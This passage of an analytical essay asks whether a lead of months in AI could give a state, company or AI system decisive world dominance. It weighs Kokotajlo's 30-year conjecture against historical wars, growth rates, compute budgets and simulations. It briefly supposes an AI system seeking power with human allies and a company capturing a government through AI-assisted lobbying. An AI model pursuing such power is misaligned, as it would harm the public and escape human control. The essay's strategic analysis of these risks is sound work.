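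Economic growth gives a rough idea of how large a gap Kokotajlo had in mind. Bostrom cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that an industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, which means it grows by a factor of 27 in 30 years. A 3-year lead at 10 times that pace, or a 0.3-year lead at 100 times, would be the same gap. But Bostrom notes that the world economy as a whole has not reached Hanson's industrial rate, and his projection from the previous 50 years implies a doubling about every 17 years. At that rate, the economy grows by only a little more than a factor of three in 30 years. The conjecture therefore leaves the size of the decisive gap very uncertain, even if 30 years is the right lead for the industrial era.

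The 1991 Gulf War is the best evidence for the 30-year figure. Situational Awareness puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. The two armies were of similar size, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Afghanistan is evidence against the conjecture. One reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that most of the serious weapons in the country when the United States invaded dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The technological gap was about as large as the conjecture requires, yet the invasion ended in political defeat. The Gulf War coalition aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, whereas dominating the world would be more like controlling Afghanistan on a far larger scale. Neither war is a good test of the conjecture, since the United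 States used only part of its strength in both.

The same reader doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910, because its army needed more fuel, steel and munitions than the earlier world could have supplied. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have seized Western Europe first, or reorganized its economy in a year or two, but he later conceded that the objection might be right. It also applies to AI, because a country with the best models still needs chips, electricity and factories, and some of its suppliers may be abroad.

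How much a lead matters can also depend on allies. Some of KatjaGrace's commenters cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated empires of millions. Others replied that disease had weakened the empires and that many local people had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo thought that an AI system trying to seize power could find human allies too. That possibility makes a small technological lead more dangerous, but it also means the length of the lead alone would not predict the outcome.

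### Years or ideas?

After Kokotajlo corrected his argument about whether leads last, a reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the gap in ideas rather than the gap in time. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. He suggested looking for evidence that the number of years of lead needed to dominate has fallen in step with the rise in ideas found each year.

His conjecture implies that the decisive gap is a fixed number of ideas. If a 30-year lead is decisive when the leader finds 30 ideas a year, that number is 900. At 300 ideas a year, a three-year lead gives the same gap.

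This changes what his correction means. In the earlier example of mostly shared progress, the leader's gap grew from 90 ideas to 100 while its lag fell from three years to four months. If 900 ideas are decisive, the leader went from having a tenth of the necessary gap to having a ninth. Its advantage in power barely changed, even though progress sped up and it lost most of its lead in time. Faster progress makes a short lead decisive only if the gap in ideas also grows, which happens if the leader keeps enough of its discoveries to itself.

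### Nations and companies

The 30-year figure came from comparing great powers, and a smaller actor would need a larger lead. Christiano argued in a contribution to KatjaGrace's summary that a small group with better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

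The largest AI companies now spend much more than a billion dollars a year. A company with $100 billion would need a hundredfold increase to reach the same level, while one with $1 billion would need a 10,000-fold increase. At Hanson's industrial rate, these increases take 42 and 84 years respectively. Kokotajlo's range would then become about five months to four years for the richer company, and ten months to eight years for the poorer one.

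Christiano had no such doubts about major countries, but Kokotajlo thought a company could avoid fighting a government by gaining control of one, for example through AI-assisted lobbying. The relevant gap would then be in persuasion and political skill, where the company's budget matters less.

A capable AI system also might not give any one actor an advantage. KatjaGrace notes that copies of one system could together outproduce humanity while working for many different owners. This is what usually happens when a company sells its technology. It is another reason to ask who controls the leading models as well as how good they are.

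### Enough time to use the lead

Nuclear weapons set an absolute requirement for decisive advantage. To meet the test in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state would have to be able to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. It would need to find submarines and mobile launchers, hit them precisely, and intercept the missiles that survived. A country might be far ahead in AI and still be unable to do this.

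It would also have to build the necessary satellites, sensors and missiles before its rivals caught up. Sytsma gives construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centers and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. If military systems on a similar scale took as long, a seven-month lead would run out before they were finished, unless AI had sped up construction too. Situational Awareness suggests that a lead of months might be enough because hacking alone could shut down an enemy's forces. The disagreement is partly about how much of a decisive attack could be carried out with software.

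Rivals might act before the leader builds superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, states that care most about survival have reason to prevent a rival from getting it, even at the risk of war. If so, a large, visible lead may be more dangerous to its holder than a smaller or less certain one.

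An economic advantage would take longer to build up. Sytsma simulated initial leads of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of simulations with a three-month lead and 62 percent with a two-year lead. The two sides converged in about 20 percent of simulations regardless of the initial lead, because the model's equations are linear with constant parameters. The strength of the feedbacks therefore determines whether a gap eventually closes, and the initial lead affects only its size. The simulations can't show whether a longer lead would itself strengthen those feedbacks.

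### Are today's leads long enough?

China's measured lag of three to nine months overlaps the lower end of Kokotajlo's range, which runs from just under four months to three years. The overlap is not evidence that the American lead is decisive, because each figure in the range applies only at a particular speed of progress. The table shows how fast progress would have to be for each of several leads to equal 30 years of industrial-era progress.

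| Lead | Equivalent if progress were 10 times as fast | Speed-up needed to equal 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days (Anthropic over OpenAI, November 2026) | 80 days | about 1,400 times |
| 3 months (China, lowest estimate) | 2.5 years | 120 times |
| 9 months (China, highest estimate) | 7.5 years | 40 times |
| 3 years | 30 years | 10 times |

The speed in the table is that of technology as a whole. At even 10 times Hanson's industrial rate, the world economy would double every seven and a half months, and it is growing far more slowly than that. The pace of AI progress has recently doubled, but only relative to AI's own past, so that doubling can't be used as the speed-up in the table. A lead could become important sooner in a field such as hacking, where most tasks are carried out by software, but the capability gap in that field would be better evidence of the lead's importance than its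 length in months.

The lag may also change before progress is fast enough to make the lead decisive. If shared advances cut China's lag from nine months to one while progress became 40 times as fast, the American lead would equal a little over three years of industrial-era progress, about a ninth of what Kokotajlo thought decisive.
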